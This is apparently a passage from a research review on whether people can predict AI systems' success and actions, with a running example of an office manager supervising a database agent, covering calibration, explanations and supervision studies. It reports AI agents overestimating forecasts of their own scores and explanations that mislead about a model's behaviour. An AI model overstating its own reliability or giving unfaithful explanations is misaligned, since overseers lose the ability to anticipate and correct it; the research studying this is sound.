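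A group's average error can be zero even when every guess is wrong, as when half the participants guess six too many and the other half six too few. Researchers should also report the average size of the errors, regardless of direction, and whether participants who guess higher scores actually have higher scores.

Researchers can also ask people how confident they are in each prediction. In Hong and Roth's experiment on changed questions, human participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were about what the model would answer, then guessed. Such ratings can show whether people are right more often when they feel surer, but not whether they are overconfident, because a rating of 4 doesn't correspond to any particular percentage. To measure overconfidence, researchers could instead ask for the percent chance that each prediction is right, and they could score the replies with the Brier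 score like any other forecast.

### Freezing the task to ask what comes next

When the manager watches the agent and can interrupt it, she also needs situation awareness, which means noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Asking her to rate her own awareness doesn't work well, because she doesn't know what she has missed.

Researchers in aviation use a more direct method. They stop a simulation mid-task, hide the displays, ask the operator about the situation, and compare the answers with the simulation's true state. Endsley's *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* reports two studies of this technique and concludes that the interruptions are not intrusive. Researchers can pause a software agent fairly easily too, by holding its next command until the manager has answered. They could ask which records the agent changed last, why it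 skipped a group of customers, and what it will do next. Only the last answer is a prediction of the agent's actions, so researchers should report it separately from an overall awareness score, which would mix it with memory and understanding.

Hiding the log makes the test depend on memory, although in real work the manager could look at it again. Researchers could leave the log visible and time her answers instead. This would better fit the watching stage, where speed matters, but she would have to answer while still supervising the agent.

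Researchers should freeze the task at a mixture of random moments and moments just before dangerous steps. Random moments will mostly fall on routine steps, where the question is easy, but if the task freezes only before dangerous steps, people will soon take every pause as a warning. Researchers should also vary the questions, because someone who has already answered two questions about deletions will start watching for deletions.

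Each measure suits some kinds of prediction better than others:

| Measure | Kind of prediction it suits | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage correct | Outcome or action predictions on one fixed set of tasks | Changes with the base rate |
| Brier score | Outcome predictions, and action predictions put as yes-or-no questions | Hardly distinguishes between very small probabilities |
| Logarithmic score | Rare-event predictions | Becomes infinite if something happens after a forecast of 0% |
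| Skill score | Outcome predictions at stages with different success rates | Depends on the reference, and can change when discrimination doesn't |
| Calibration | Outcome and rare-event predictions given as probabilities | Can be perfect for someone who only states the base rate |
| Area under the ROC curve | Outcome predictions used to choose which tasks to check | Ignores whether the probabilities are right |
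| d′ | Action predictions behind decisions to approve or stop a command | Relies on doubtful assumptions, and misleads when there are few harmful commands |
| Share of whole runs predicted correctly | Action predictions for a plan or a long run | Counts one harmless difference as a complete failure |
| Simulatability gain | Counterfactual predictions with and without an explanation | Leaves little room for improvement when the baseline is high |
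| Normalized Simulatability Gain | Counterfactual predictions from different baselines | Becomes unstable when the baseline is close to 100% |
| Guessed against true score | People's knowledge of their own predictions, of any kind | Guesses that are too high and too low cancel out in the average |
| Questions during a freeze | Action predictions while watching a live run | Tests memory as well as prediction |

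## Predicting whether the system will succeed

Predicting whether a system will succeed is the least demanding kind of prediction, because the forecaster doesn't have to say how the system will do the task. Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023) tested in *Human control redressed* whether people can make this prediction while watching a system work. The office manager is in roughly the same position when she follows the agent's log and can stop the run.

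### Will the spacecraft land?

The experiment used lunar lander, a video game in which the player fires a spacecraft's engines to land it between two flags before time runs out. The 119 participants, all students, first played 30 rounds. Most never landed successfully, and on average 10.5% of attempts succeeded. Then they watched recordings of 20 landings by an AI and 20 by a human pilot. Each recording stopped after 50 to 75% of the landing, and the participants guessed whether the craft would land safely. They could earn money for correct guesses but got no feedback between landings.

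The AI was a neural network that had learned the game by trial and error, not a language model. The researchers picked recordings in which the human and AI pilots succeeded equally often, so neither was easier to predict just because it was better at the game. Human players often steadied the craft in the centre and then came down between the flags, while the AI tended to fly outside the flags and slide across the ground to the pad.

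Only one of the two groups knew which pilot they were watching. The table shows how often each group guessed correctly. The last column combines the two results using the 60% success rate of the recorded landings.

| Pilot | Correct on successful landings | Correct on failed landings | Implied overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, identity known | 61.6% | 54.2% | 58.6% |
| Human, identity known | 69.8% | 65.9% | 68.2% |
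| AI, identity hidden | 58.6% | 57.5% | 58.2% |
| Human, identity hidden | 65.6% | 66.2% | 65.8% |

Participants were about nine percentage points less accurate at predicting whether the AI would succeed than whether the human would. Telling them who was flying made no significant difference, so Kandul and colleagues attribute the gap to the AI's unfamiliar way of flying rather than to participants knowing it was an AI.

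The participants didn't notice that they had predicted the human pilot more accurately than the AI. After the guessing, they estimated how many of their 20 predictions for each pilot had been correct, and they gave about the same estimate for both. On average, their estimates were close to the truth for the AI and slightly too low for the human, so they weren't overconfident about the AI. But someone who thinks they can predict an AI as well as a person has no reason to watch the AI more closely.

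Being good at the game also didn't improve participants' predictions of either pilot, but those whose own landing rate was 10 points higher believed that about two percentage points more of their predictions were correct. This is a weak test of expertise, because so few participants could land at all. Still, a manager who has cleaned databases by hand for years may not be able to tell when an agent will fail at it, especially if the agent works differently.

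### A guess of "success" every time

All four results in the table are better than random guessing, which would be right half the time and is the baseline Kandul and colleagues use. But predicting success for every landing would have been right 60% of the time, slightly more often than participants were about the AI when they knew its identity (58.6%). The researchers don't report the 58.6%, which is calculated here from group averages (0.6 × 61.6% + 0.4 × 54.2%), and some individuals may well have scored above 60%.

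The comparison is also a little unfair to the participants. They got no feedback that would have shown them the success rate, and their own attempts had mostly ended in crashes. None of them gave the same answer every time.

By the same calculation, the AI landed safely in about 67% of the cases where participants expected it to, and in about 52% of the cases where they expected a crash, so predicting success would have been slightly more accurate even then. Participants could tell the AI's safe landings from its crashes a little, with a d′ of about 0.4, compared with 0.9 for the human.

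Such weak warnings are useful only in a narrow range of situations. Suppose a supervisor steps in whenever a participant expects a crash. This works better than always or never stepping in only if a missed crash is between about 1.1 and 2 times as bad as a needless intervention. Below that range she does better by never stepping in, and above it by stepping in every time. The exact range isn't important, because people might warn more often if they knew that crashes were serious. But when failure is serious, someone who predicts it this poorly should check everything, so her predictions no longer save her any work.

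### What people infer from one answer

People often have to predict whether a system will succeed before it starts, knowing only how it did on other tasks. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make such predictions. Participants in an online survey first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly. Then they saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey, which named no particular model, collected 18,972 judgments about questions from 79 tasks, which ranged from school subjects and law to puzzles designed to be difficult for language models.

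The researchers call the pattern in these revisions the human generalization function. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions didn't change people's estimates, so the researchers had to search for pairs that did. The changes were fairly predictable. BERT, a small language model from 2018, could be trained to predict which pairs would change people's estimates with an AUC of 0.81, against 0.60 for a baseline that used only whether the first answer was right. According to BERT's predictions, wrong answers change people's estimates more often than right ones, in 46% of cases against 32%.

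People's inferences can make a more capable model less useful. Vafa and colleagues describe two models. One can do only arithmetic, and the other can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which most people would consider easier. Suppose a user gives each model 100 questions of every kind she thinks it can answer. She correctly concludes that the weaker model can do only arithmetic, and gets 100 right answers. She wrongly concludes that the stronger model can do arithmetic and both kinds of calculus, and gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good, she is better off with the weaker model.

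To see whether this happens with real systems, the researchers tested eight language models on sampled pairs of questions and compared the results with what people would have expected. They varied how sure a person has to be before using the model. When the threshold was 50%, people's expectations fitted GPT-4 best, with a score of 0.569. At 99%, they fitted GPT-4 worst (0.379) and Alpaca, a much smaller model, best (0.392).

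The reversal is small. At the 99% threshold, a question the model gets wrong counts 99 times as much as one it gets right, so the score mostly reflects how much people doubted the model on the questions it got wrong. Scores of 0.379 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for Alpaca mean that people would have given both models a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly, with GPT-4's chance only about a percentage point higher. The comparison also used 500 sampled pairs of questions, with BERT's estimates in place of real people's beliefs. At a 90% threshold, GPT-4 still had the best score.

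Another objection is that the score isn't proper. It rises in a straight line with the stated belief, so people can improve their expected score by exaggerating. However, the researchers found a similar pattern with a logarithmic score. The simpler result, that a success can raise expectations for a task on which the system will fail, is the one that applies to the office manager. In one example, Llama-2 (70B) correctly answered a question about household spending but got a short sum wrong.

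*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that when a model's answers resemble people's, researchers too may assume that its skill extends to related tasks, as a person's would. It cites work by Mancoridis and colleagues on models that can define a concept but fail to apply it. For example, a model may explain what a metaphor is but then be unable to pick one out of a text.

### What is hard for people may be easy for AI

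In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) offer "human projection" as an explanation for some of these mistakes, meaning that people assume the things they find hard are also hard for an AI system.

The assumption works well for people. Suppose a strong pupil fails 5% of easy problems and 40% of hard ones, while a weak pupil fails 20% and 80%. The weak pupil is four times as likely as the strong one to fail an easy problem, but only twice as likely to fail a hard one. So a mistake on an easy problem gives a teacher good reason to think the pupil is weak. The same reasoning misleads her about a system whose mistakes are unrelated to what people find easy.

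Dreyfuss and Raux tested ChatGPT 3.5 in August 2023 on 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT answered 82% of the problems correctly, and how hard a problem was for people had practically no relation to whether ChatGPT got it right.

They then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's performance on ten problems each, and another 222 people to predict how a randomly chosen person would do. The first group gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest. Their average forecast of 80% was almost exactly right, but they expected ChatGPT to fail more often on the hard problems, when it was about as likely to fail on the easy ones. If they had used their forecasts to decide which answers to check, they would have concentrated on the hard problems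 and missed errors on the easy ones.

Participants' reactions to new evidence followed the same pattern. Each participant saw ChatGPT succeed or fail at one problem and then revised a forecast about another. Based on the estimated effect of difficulty, a success on a very hard problem raised the forecast by about 13 percentage points more than a success on a very easy one. A failure lowered the forecast by about 5 points more if the problem was easy than if it was hard.

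#### Handing over all the work or none

One surprise may not matter much if people learn from experience, so the researchers ran another experiment. Participants decided 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or an AI, and after each decision they saw whether the problem was solved. People solved 78% of the easier problems and 23% of the harder ones, while the AI solved 66% of each kind. At the end, participants chose who would do ten problems of each kind.

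The best choice was to give the AI only the harder problems, which would produce 14.4 correct answers on average, compared with 13.2 for giving it every problem. Yet 34% of participants gave it every problem when it had a name, a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if being typed. When the researchers presented the same AI as a "black box", only 15% did, and the share who made the best choice rose from 55% to 73%.

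Dreyfuss and Raux prove that someone who fully projects human difficulty onto an AI can never settle on using it for just one kind of task. If the AI beats people at hard problems, such a person concludes that it is more able and must beat them at easy ones too. But more than half of the participants did settle on using the AI for just one kind of task, even when it looked human-like, so most of them can't have been projecting fully.

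The evidence that the plainer presentation improved choices comes from only 117 people. In an earlier sample of 309, the plainer presentation also reduced the share who gave the AI everything, but it didn't increase the share who made the best choice. The researchers think the earlier participants misjudged which problems were hard for people, so they told the later group which problems were at grade-school level and which were at high-school level.

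#### Strange mistakes and parenting advice

The field experiment used Dewey, a chatbot that matches parents' questions to answers that people have already checked. When Dewey fails, it usually gives a good answer to a different question. A person might make some of these mistakes, such as explaining where to install a car seat when a parent asked which brand to buy. Recommending a brand of baby food would be just as useless to that parent, but a much stranger mistake.

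The researchers showed 905 people, most of them parents of young children, three useful answers from a chatbot called Dewey, followed by two useless ones. One group saw understandable mistakes and the other saw strange ones, which other parents had rated as equally useless. People's estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% further after the strange mistakes than after the understandable ones. At the end, 39% of those who had seen strange mistakes chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who had seen understandable ones. Over the next three weeks, only 1.3% of the group that saw strange mistakes (about 6 people) and 3.3% of the other group (about 15 people) used Dewey.

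Here projection made people too reluctant to use a usually helpful system, whereas in the mathematics experiment it led some to hand over too much. In both cases, people judged the whole system by what a mistake or a success would suggest about a person. An office manager might likewise stop using an agent that merges "Ann Lee" with "Lee Ann Motors", but keep one that makes more mistakes if she understands them.

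How hard people find a problem can help predict whether an AI system will solve it. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found that problems people consider harder were also harder for successive models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. But the larger and more recent models still made some mistakes on easy problems, so there was no level of difficulty below which a user could safely stop checking. People who did check often overlooked errors. The models are now old, and their error rates are mainly of historical interest. But together with the mathematics experiment, the study shows that the link between human and AI difficulty depends on the model and the task, so users can't assume it will hold when either changes.

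### Learning too slowly from success and failure

Users need to correct unreliable first impressions as results come in. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured how quickly they do so. The 240 participants each worked through ten items in each of three tasks with what appeared to be one AI assistant, for 7,200 trials in total. The researchers scripted the answers instead of using a live model, so that the assistant was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning a day's travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures.

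On each item, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and said how likely the AI was to get the next one right. The researchers compared each change of belief with the one that Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, would prescribe:

Bayesian change = (result − current belief) ÷ (n + t)

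The result is 100% if the AI was right and 0% if it was wrong. Here, t is the number of answers seen so far, including the new one, and n is how firmly the person holds her starting belief, measured as if she had already seen that many answers. To estimate n, the researchers asked people before each task what they would believe both if the AI's next answer was right and if it was wrong.

Suppose the manager starts with a belief of 70%. She says that one right answer would move her to 73% and one wrong answer to 63%, which fits an n of 9. The AI then gets its first answer wrong:

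Bayesian change = (0% − 70%) ÷ (9 + 1) = −7 percentage points

Her belief should now be 63%. But participants' beliefs moved only 0.52 times as far as the formula prescribed, so a typical participant in her place would lower their belief by about 3.6 points, to 66.4%.

The shortfall adds up over repeated updates. If the AI gets three of the first ten answers right, the formula lowers her estimate of its accuracy from 70% to 49%. If she moves only 0.52 times as far each time, her estimate ends at 59%, nearly twice the AI's true accuracy of 30%.

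"Half as far" is a rough figure. The benchmark comes partly from what people said they would do in a hypothetical case, and noise from careless answers could make their real updates look too small. Many of these answers also failed quality checks. But when the researchers relaxed the checks or filled the gaps with standard values, the estimates stayed between 0.47 and 0.49.

Beliefs also carried over from one task to the next. When a participant's belief at the end of one task was 10 points higher, the starting belief for the next task was about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues consider this a mistake, because the tasks were unrelated and a rational user would start afresh. That seems too strict. If a user doesn't know whether an assistant that plans trips well also checks grammar well, she can reasonably give some weight to how it did on the earlier task. In this experiment, though,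 earlier beliefs were a poor guide, since the assistant's accuracy could fall from 90% to 30% between tasks.

This combination matters when people hand over work in stages. A manager who has watched an agent merge duplicates successfully for a month may carry over part of her high opinion when she asks it to write to customers. If the agent is bad at this, she will be slow to find out. She may also lack the participants' advantage of seeing the right answer within moments of every decision.

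When a participant's belief in the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher, the odds that they would let it answer the next item were roughly 17 to 20% higher. Among people with the same belief about the AI, those who were more confident in their own ability delegated less. The researchers conclude that beliefs drive delegation. Participants stated their beliefs before deciding, which supports that conclusion, but the researchers didn't assign beliefs at random, so something else could have influenced both the beliefs and the decisions.

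Here, "delegation" meant accepting one answer to one question. An agent that runs all night can do more damage before people revise their beliefs about it. Before seeing the AI do anything, people estimated its accuracy about 8 points higher for each additional point they scored on a five-point scale of general trust in automation.

### When users are more confident than the system

Besides past results, users may be able to use a system's internal confidence to predict whether it will succeed. Language models assign probabilities to possible answers, and these can indicate how likely an answer is to be right. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) examined whether this information reaches users. The study compared the internal confidence of GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o with the confidence of people who read the models' answers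 and explanations.

People tended to overestimate how accurate the models' answers were. Their confidence was also a worse guide to which answers were right than the models' own probabilities. If a model gives its answer a 60% probability but writes a fluent explanation with no sign of doubt, a reader might think the answer is 85% likely to be right. The researchers call this 25-point difference the calibration gap. Longer explanations increased people's confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to reflect the model's own uncertainty narrowed the calibration gap and helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

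This remedy depends on the system judging its own work accurately, and the evidence that AI agents can do so is mixed. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on long engineering tasks, had each model read the log of its own run and forecast its score on test cases it hadn't seen during the work. Every model's average forecast was too high, by amounts ranging from 13 points for Beam 1.0 to 40 points for Gemini 4 Argon. The forecasts were too high although the instructions pointed out the difference between the visible and hidden cases and asked for the main risk, which should have made the models more cautious. If the office manager relied on one of these agents to tell her how well its work would hold up, she would expect too much.

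*rTaste* (2026) reports more favourable results. Agents designed research experiments and forecast whether a stated event would occur in them. Their Brier score was 0.192, against 0.240 for a forecast based on the base rate, which is a skill score of 20%. GPT-6 Astra and three other models gave probabilities that were too high, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 gave probabilities that were too low. Designing the experiment gave the agents no measurable advantage in forecasting its results. A language model that read only the agent's registered plans and the research paper the agent started from did about as well, and the average forecast of six such readers scored slightly better, at 0.179.

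Both studies scored forecasts by models, not by the people who use them. A brief search of recent preprints found no study that repeats the experiments on people's predictions with current agents, though one may exist. Mittal and colleagues' survey of users is the closest in subject, but its respondents described failures after they had happened, so there are no forecasts to score. Researchers could easily run a repeat by asking users before each task for the percentage chance that the agent will succeed, showing them the agent's own forecast, and asking again. They would need to test several models, because a user who has learned to lower one agent's estimates by 20 points would make her predictions worse by doing the same with an agent whose estimates are already too low.

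## Predicting what the system will do

Predicting what an agent will do is harder than predicting whether it will succeed, because an agent usually has many possible next actions but can only succeed or fail. Most experiments have therefore limited the choices by using simple games or yes-or-no questions.

### Guessing the next move in a game

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a game in which a character moves around a grid, avoids walls and carries coloured blocks, with six possible actions at each step. The researchers wrote ten short programs to control the character. Some followed a fixed pattern, such as patrolling the grid, and others pursued a goal, such as finding every green block. Participants watched the character for 20 steps and then predicted its next five actions. In one version a program controlled the character, and in another a person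 had controlled it while acting out one of the ten behaviours.

Random guessing would get each move right one time in six, and all five right about once in 7,800 attempts. Jha and colleagues compared people with ROTE, an algorithm that has a language model write many small programs that could explain the moves so far, and gives more weight to those that fit best. On the program-controlled characters, the difference between people and ROTE was not statistically significant, although the study may have been too small to detect a modest difference. ROTE also matched people when a person controlled the character, but it did better on some repetitive rules, such as "move up if possible, otherwise down". People were much better at anticipating a clockwise patrol or an attempt to move all the pink blocks to a corner, which suggests that they predict well when they recognise what a character is trying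 to do.

The game made this easy because participants could see the whole grid and each character followed one simple rule from start to finish. Jha and colleagues also tested agents run by language models, which did household chores in a simulator, could see only part of the house and chose from 19 tools. That test is closer to an office manager's situation with her database agent, but algorithms, not people, made the predictions in it.

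A manager also has to predict what an agent will do when its circumstances change. When the researchers moved program-controlled characters to a new grid, ROTE still predicted their actions, though less accurately. They didn't test this with people. The evidence on how people make predictions when circumstances change comes from simpler tests, in which a model answers one question and then a slightly different one.

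### One question and a changed version of it

Hong and Roth ran such a test with 28 student volunteers, most of whom used language models often. A participant might see a question about whether the top of Mount Fuji would stick out of the Sea of Japan, along with the model's answer, yes. She then sees the same question, but supposing the sea is 4,000 metres higher. She rates her confidence from 1 to 5, predicts whether the model will say yes or no, and writes a sentence or two explaining why. In a second phase, she does the same but can also see the model's explanation. Hong and Roth told participants to predict the model's answer even if they thought it would be wrong.

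The model was GPT-4, and the researchers changed each of 50 questions in seven ways. With explanations, people's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38. The gain in accuracy is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. The rise in confidence is much larger, but practice may have contributed to it because the explanations always came in the second phase.

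Accuracy depended far more on how the researchers had changed the question than on whether people saw an explanation:

| Change to the question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A quantity word became stronger or weaker, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| A similar or broader term replaced the key term | 76% | 80% |
| The question now included supporting facts | 76% | 82% |
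| An "if" clause changed the conditions so as to reverse the answer | 36% | 40% |
| Llama-3.3 wrote a follow-up question | 58% | 58% |
| GPT-3.5 wrote a follow-up question | 56% | 54% |
| GPT-4 wrote a follow-up question | 46% | 47% |

When the conditions changed, people did worse than a coin toss. On a yes-or-no question, this means they often expected the model to repeat its answer when it changed it, or to change its answer when it repeated it. The accuracy figures don't distinguish between these two errors. Changed conditions are the important case for the manager. She wants to know what the agent will do when the address-checking service is down, and being able to predict what it will do when the service has a different name is little help.

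The participants' written reasons help show why the explanations made so little difference. An explanation helped when it stated a rule that also applied to the changed question. One participant read that a school lunch programme gives free or cheap meals to eligible students, and inferred that the model would not think lunch was guaranteed to everyone. When the changed question altered a condition that the explanation didn't mention, people had no basis for a prediction. Some explanations also led people to abandon a correct first guess. An explanation about mail carriers compared their work with more dangerous jobs, which led one participant to conclude that the model would call police work dangerous.

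If the agent explains that it merged two records because the phone numbers matched, the manager may be able to predict what it will do when the numbers differ, but the explanation won't help her predict what it will do when one record has no phone number.

### When an AI system makes the predictions

Testing people is slow, so researchers often have a language model make the predictions instead. In the same study, explanations improved the accuracy of a weaker AI judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, by about 30 percentage points on average, and of a stronger one, GPT-4.1, by about 15. The stronger judge had less room to improve because it could already predict more answers without explanations. Explanations usually helped the weaker judge most when the question's key term was replaced, while the stronger judge's gains were among the largest when a quantity word was changed.

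Both gains are far larger than the two points for people, but the judges, unlike people, could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong prediction. In one comparison, the weaker judge guessed on 56.6% of the questions without explanations and 91.4% with them. Its overall accuracy rose from 47.6% to 80.7%, but its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 84.3% to 88.2%. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined, its overall accuracy would have risen from about 69% to 85%, about half the original gain. Much of the apparent benefit therefore came from the judge answering more often.

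The AI judge was also a poor substitute for people because its predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time on the questions both answered.

In Hong and Roth's later study, which used questions about short passages, a model's step-by-step reasoning improved an AI judge's exact predictions by 18 to 24 points, while explanations that the model wrote after answering improved them by only 3 to 4 points. In the study with human volunteers, the two kinds of explanation had been about equally useful to the AI judges, so the advantage of step-by-step reasoning may depend on the task. Telling the judge which sentence in the passage had most influenced the model's answer improved its predictions by 10 to 17 points, but the gain was only about 2 points when a language model turned the selected evidence into a more fluent explanation.

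One model's reasoning also helped the judge predict other models. Llama 3's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and of two other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. About three quarters of the benefit therefore seems to come from information about the passage and the question, which would help predict any competent model. The rest may reflect something particular to Llama 3.

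### Ordinary cases and strange ones

Two larger studies from 2026 seem to conflict on whether explanations help. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who might have heart disease. Five language models, some of which were also among the 18, predicted how each model would judge the second case, with and without that model's explanation of the first. The explanations made predictions more accurate for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. This was 11.0 to 36.5% of the possible improvement, a measure called Normalized Simulatability Gain. The same calculation for Hong and Roth's human participants gives about 5%, though the models and questions were different.

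The normalised gain varied widely between tasks. It was 42.8% for diabetes cases but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas about which pedestrians a car should hit. In one dilemma, four men would die if the car continued straight and four women would die if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that it would avoid taking active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Anyone who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would continue again. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors get the answer wrong after reading it. This happened in about 6 to 9% of cases for the larger models and up to 15% for the smallest.

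The less favourable evidence comes from *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026). An AI investigator searched tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, for unexpected behaviour rather than ordinary cases, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, a user asked the model Gemma 3 to explain an animation script. The script contained a function that returned random whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min". When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts.

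The researchers used these experiments as a prediction test. A predictor read the original conversation and a proposed edit, then gave the probability that the edit would substantially change the behaviour. The correct answer was yes if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it changed it by 15 or less. The investigator had thought even the edits that made little or no difference were worth trying, so the predictor couldn't dismiss them as obviously irrelevant.

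Karvonen and colleagues tested two kinds of help. The first was access to three tools that read a model's internal activity as it processes text. None of the tools improved predictions by Claude Opus 4.8 or by predictors from two other companies. The tools' output usually included both the edited feature and the strange behaviour. But one tool that describes internal activity in words linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that worked.

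They also trained models to explain their own behaviour, using the investigator's findings as examples. These explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because many of their confident, specific claims about what would change the behaviour were wrong.

The two studies differ in several ways that could account for this:

- In the study by Mayne and colleagues, general reasoning was often enough. An explanation from a model in a different family that had given the same answer was about nine tenths as useful as the model's own. Karvonen and colleagues picked out cases where a model had done something odd, so an account of what a sensible model would do is less likely to help.
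- In the medical cases, the predictor could see which one or two features of the patient had changed. In a long prompt, almost any phrase could be the cause.
- Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their predictors were not the most capable models available. A strong predictor can work out more from the conversation alone, so a good explanation adds less and a wrong one can do more harm. Hong and Roth's stronger judge also gained less than their weaker one.
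- The misleading explanations came from models trained to write like an investigator who had run experiments. They may have learned to state firm conclusions without having the evidence for them.

Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most. A direct test would be to give a very strong predictor the explanations from ordinary medical cases and see whether the benefit disappears.

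Training worked better when the question was narrower. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to answer yes-or-no questions about whether a particular edit would have changed what they did. On new cases, these models predicted their own behaviour about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 predicted it from reading the conversation. A manager with an agent trained this way might learn more by asking "Would you have merged these records if the phone numbers had differed?" than by asking why it merged them. If she can rerun the agent on a copy of the database with different phone numbers, she can test this directly instead of asking.

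Both studies used AI predictors, so they can't show which result would hold for people. A manager who knows her customer records well might already predict the agent so accurately that a confident but wrong explanation would make her predictions worse. A newcomer might gain from the same explanation because he has no better information. Of these studies, only Hong and Roth's had people read a language model's explanations and then predict its answers, and the explanations hardly changed their accuracy.

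### The next action of a coding agent

Coding agents leave detailed logs, which researchers can use to measure how regular the agents' behaviour is. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that read a report of a software problem and searched the code for the files that needed changing. The researchers built a statistical model to predict both which tool the agent would use next and what it would use it on. They tested the model at 7,616 points in 488 runs.

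The model's first guess was right 15.0% of the time. The correct action was among its top three guesses 26.0% of the time and its top ten 48.4% of the time. An average run had about 16 such points, so its first guess would be right two or three times per run.

Some kinds of action were much easier to predict than others. The agent's action was among the top three guesses 58.2% of the time for tools that need no target, 18.5% for actions on a particular file or folder, and 2.9% when the agent wrote a new search query. The last figure is low partly because the scoring was strict. Someone who expects the agent to search for the code that handles login errors may understand the agent well without knowing which words it will type.

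The best clue to where the agent would go next was the result it had just received. About two thirds of its steps involved something it hadn't visited before. For these steps, a model that used only the most recent output had the right target in its top three guesses 32.6% of the time, compared with 5.8% for a model based on how the files in the code depend on one another. A programmer who knows how the code fits together might therefore predict the agent worse than someone who reads the last few lines of the log. Predictions were more accurate after a search, when the next action was in the top three guesses 46.9% of the time, than after the agent read a file, when the figure was 16.0%.

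People might predict the agent's actions better than the statistical model did. The model relied mainly on patterns in what the agent had seen and which tools it used, while a person could also think about what the software problem requires. But a person would have to do this while the agent kept working, and He and colleagues didn't test how well people predict. They also studied an agent that only had to find files, and a supervisor usually doesn't need to know which file it will read next. She does need to know if an agent is about to delete a file, and such actions might be easier or harder to predict.

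People might find it easier to learn which tasks make the agent erratic than to predict its next action. He et al. restarted runs several times from the same points and found that the variation in results depended mainly on the task and much less on the particular step. A manager who can't guess the agent's next action might still notice that it handles duplicate records much the same way every time but foreign addresses differently on each run. She could then let it merge duplicates on its own and approve each change to the foreign addresses herself.

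Her confidence may be a poor guide to when she can do this. The statistical model's probabilities were least reliable when it rated only a few actions as likely, because the agent often did something else. A person who can think of only two things the agent might do could make the same mistake.

### Ranking agents before and after seeing them work

In *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026), 16 people who already used coding agents predicted how well different agents would handle their own work. Each provided a recording of a past session, which the researchers used to build a simulated user that could reply to new agents roughly as that person would have. They then replayed part of the session with three agents, for up to three turns each. Participants predicted how the agents would rank, read the replays without knowing which agent was which, and then ranked the agents again.

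Fourteen of the 16 participants changed their ranking of the three agents, and ten changed their first choice. Three agents can be ranked in only six ways, so if the two rankings were unrelated, about 13 of the 16 would change their order and about 11 would change their first choice. On these two counts, the participants' predictions matched their later rankings about as well as random orderings would have.

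The sample is too small to rule out that users have some ability to predict which agent they will prefer. The second ranking is also a noisy standard, because it rests on three turns of work and participants thought that only 49% of the simulated replies sounded like them, with another 38% partly so. Still, the mistakes had a pattern, in that participants on average expected too much of the large models Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol and too little of smaller ones. Of the 16 participants, 12 said they had learned that a smaller, cheaper model was enough for their session. Participants may have based their predictions on a model's reputation, which is a poor guide to how it will handle a particular task.

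Kim and colleagues asked which agent would do best, not what each agent would do. The longest forecast in any of these experiments covered five moves in a grid game. Nobody had to predict a coding agent's run of 50 or 100 actions before it began. These studies also don't show how much an agent's plan helps developers predict its run, though developers may treat the plan as a guide. Researchers could test this by showing one group the request and plan from a recorded session and another group only the request, then asking both groups to predict which files the agent changed, whether it installed anything, and where it stopped to ask for help.

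## What cockpits, cars and control rooms show about stepping back from a task

Researchers studied people who supervise autopilots, self-driving features and industrial plants long before AI agents existed. Many of their experiments kept the task the same and varied how much of it the machine did, so if people coped worse when the machine did more, a harder or longer task couldn't explain it. The experiments measured things that depend on predicting the machine's next action, such as how well people took over when the automation failed, but most didn't ask people to make those predictions.

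### Why people who only watch get worse at taking over

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation can make the operator's job harder, and that a more advanced system may depend more on its operator. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. Taking over a failing system requires more skill than usual, but the operator has had little practice because the system normally does the work.

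Operators can lose manual skill if they don't use it. Experienced operators can move a plant's output to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while beginners overshoot and make the output swing around the target. An expert who has spent a long time watching may control the plant like a beginner. If the output then swings, the expert may not know whether the plant is faulty or the adjustments were clumsy.

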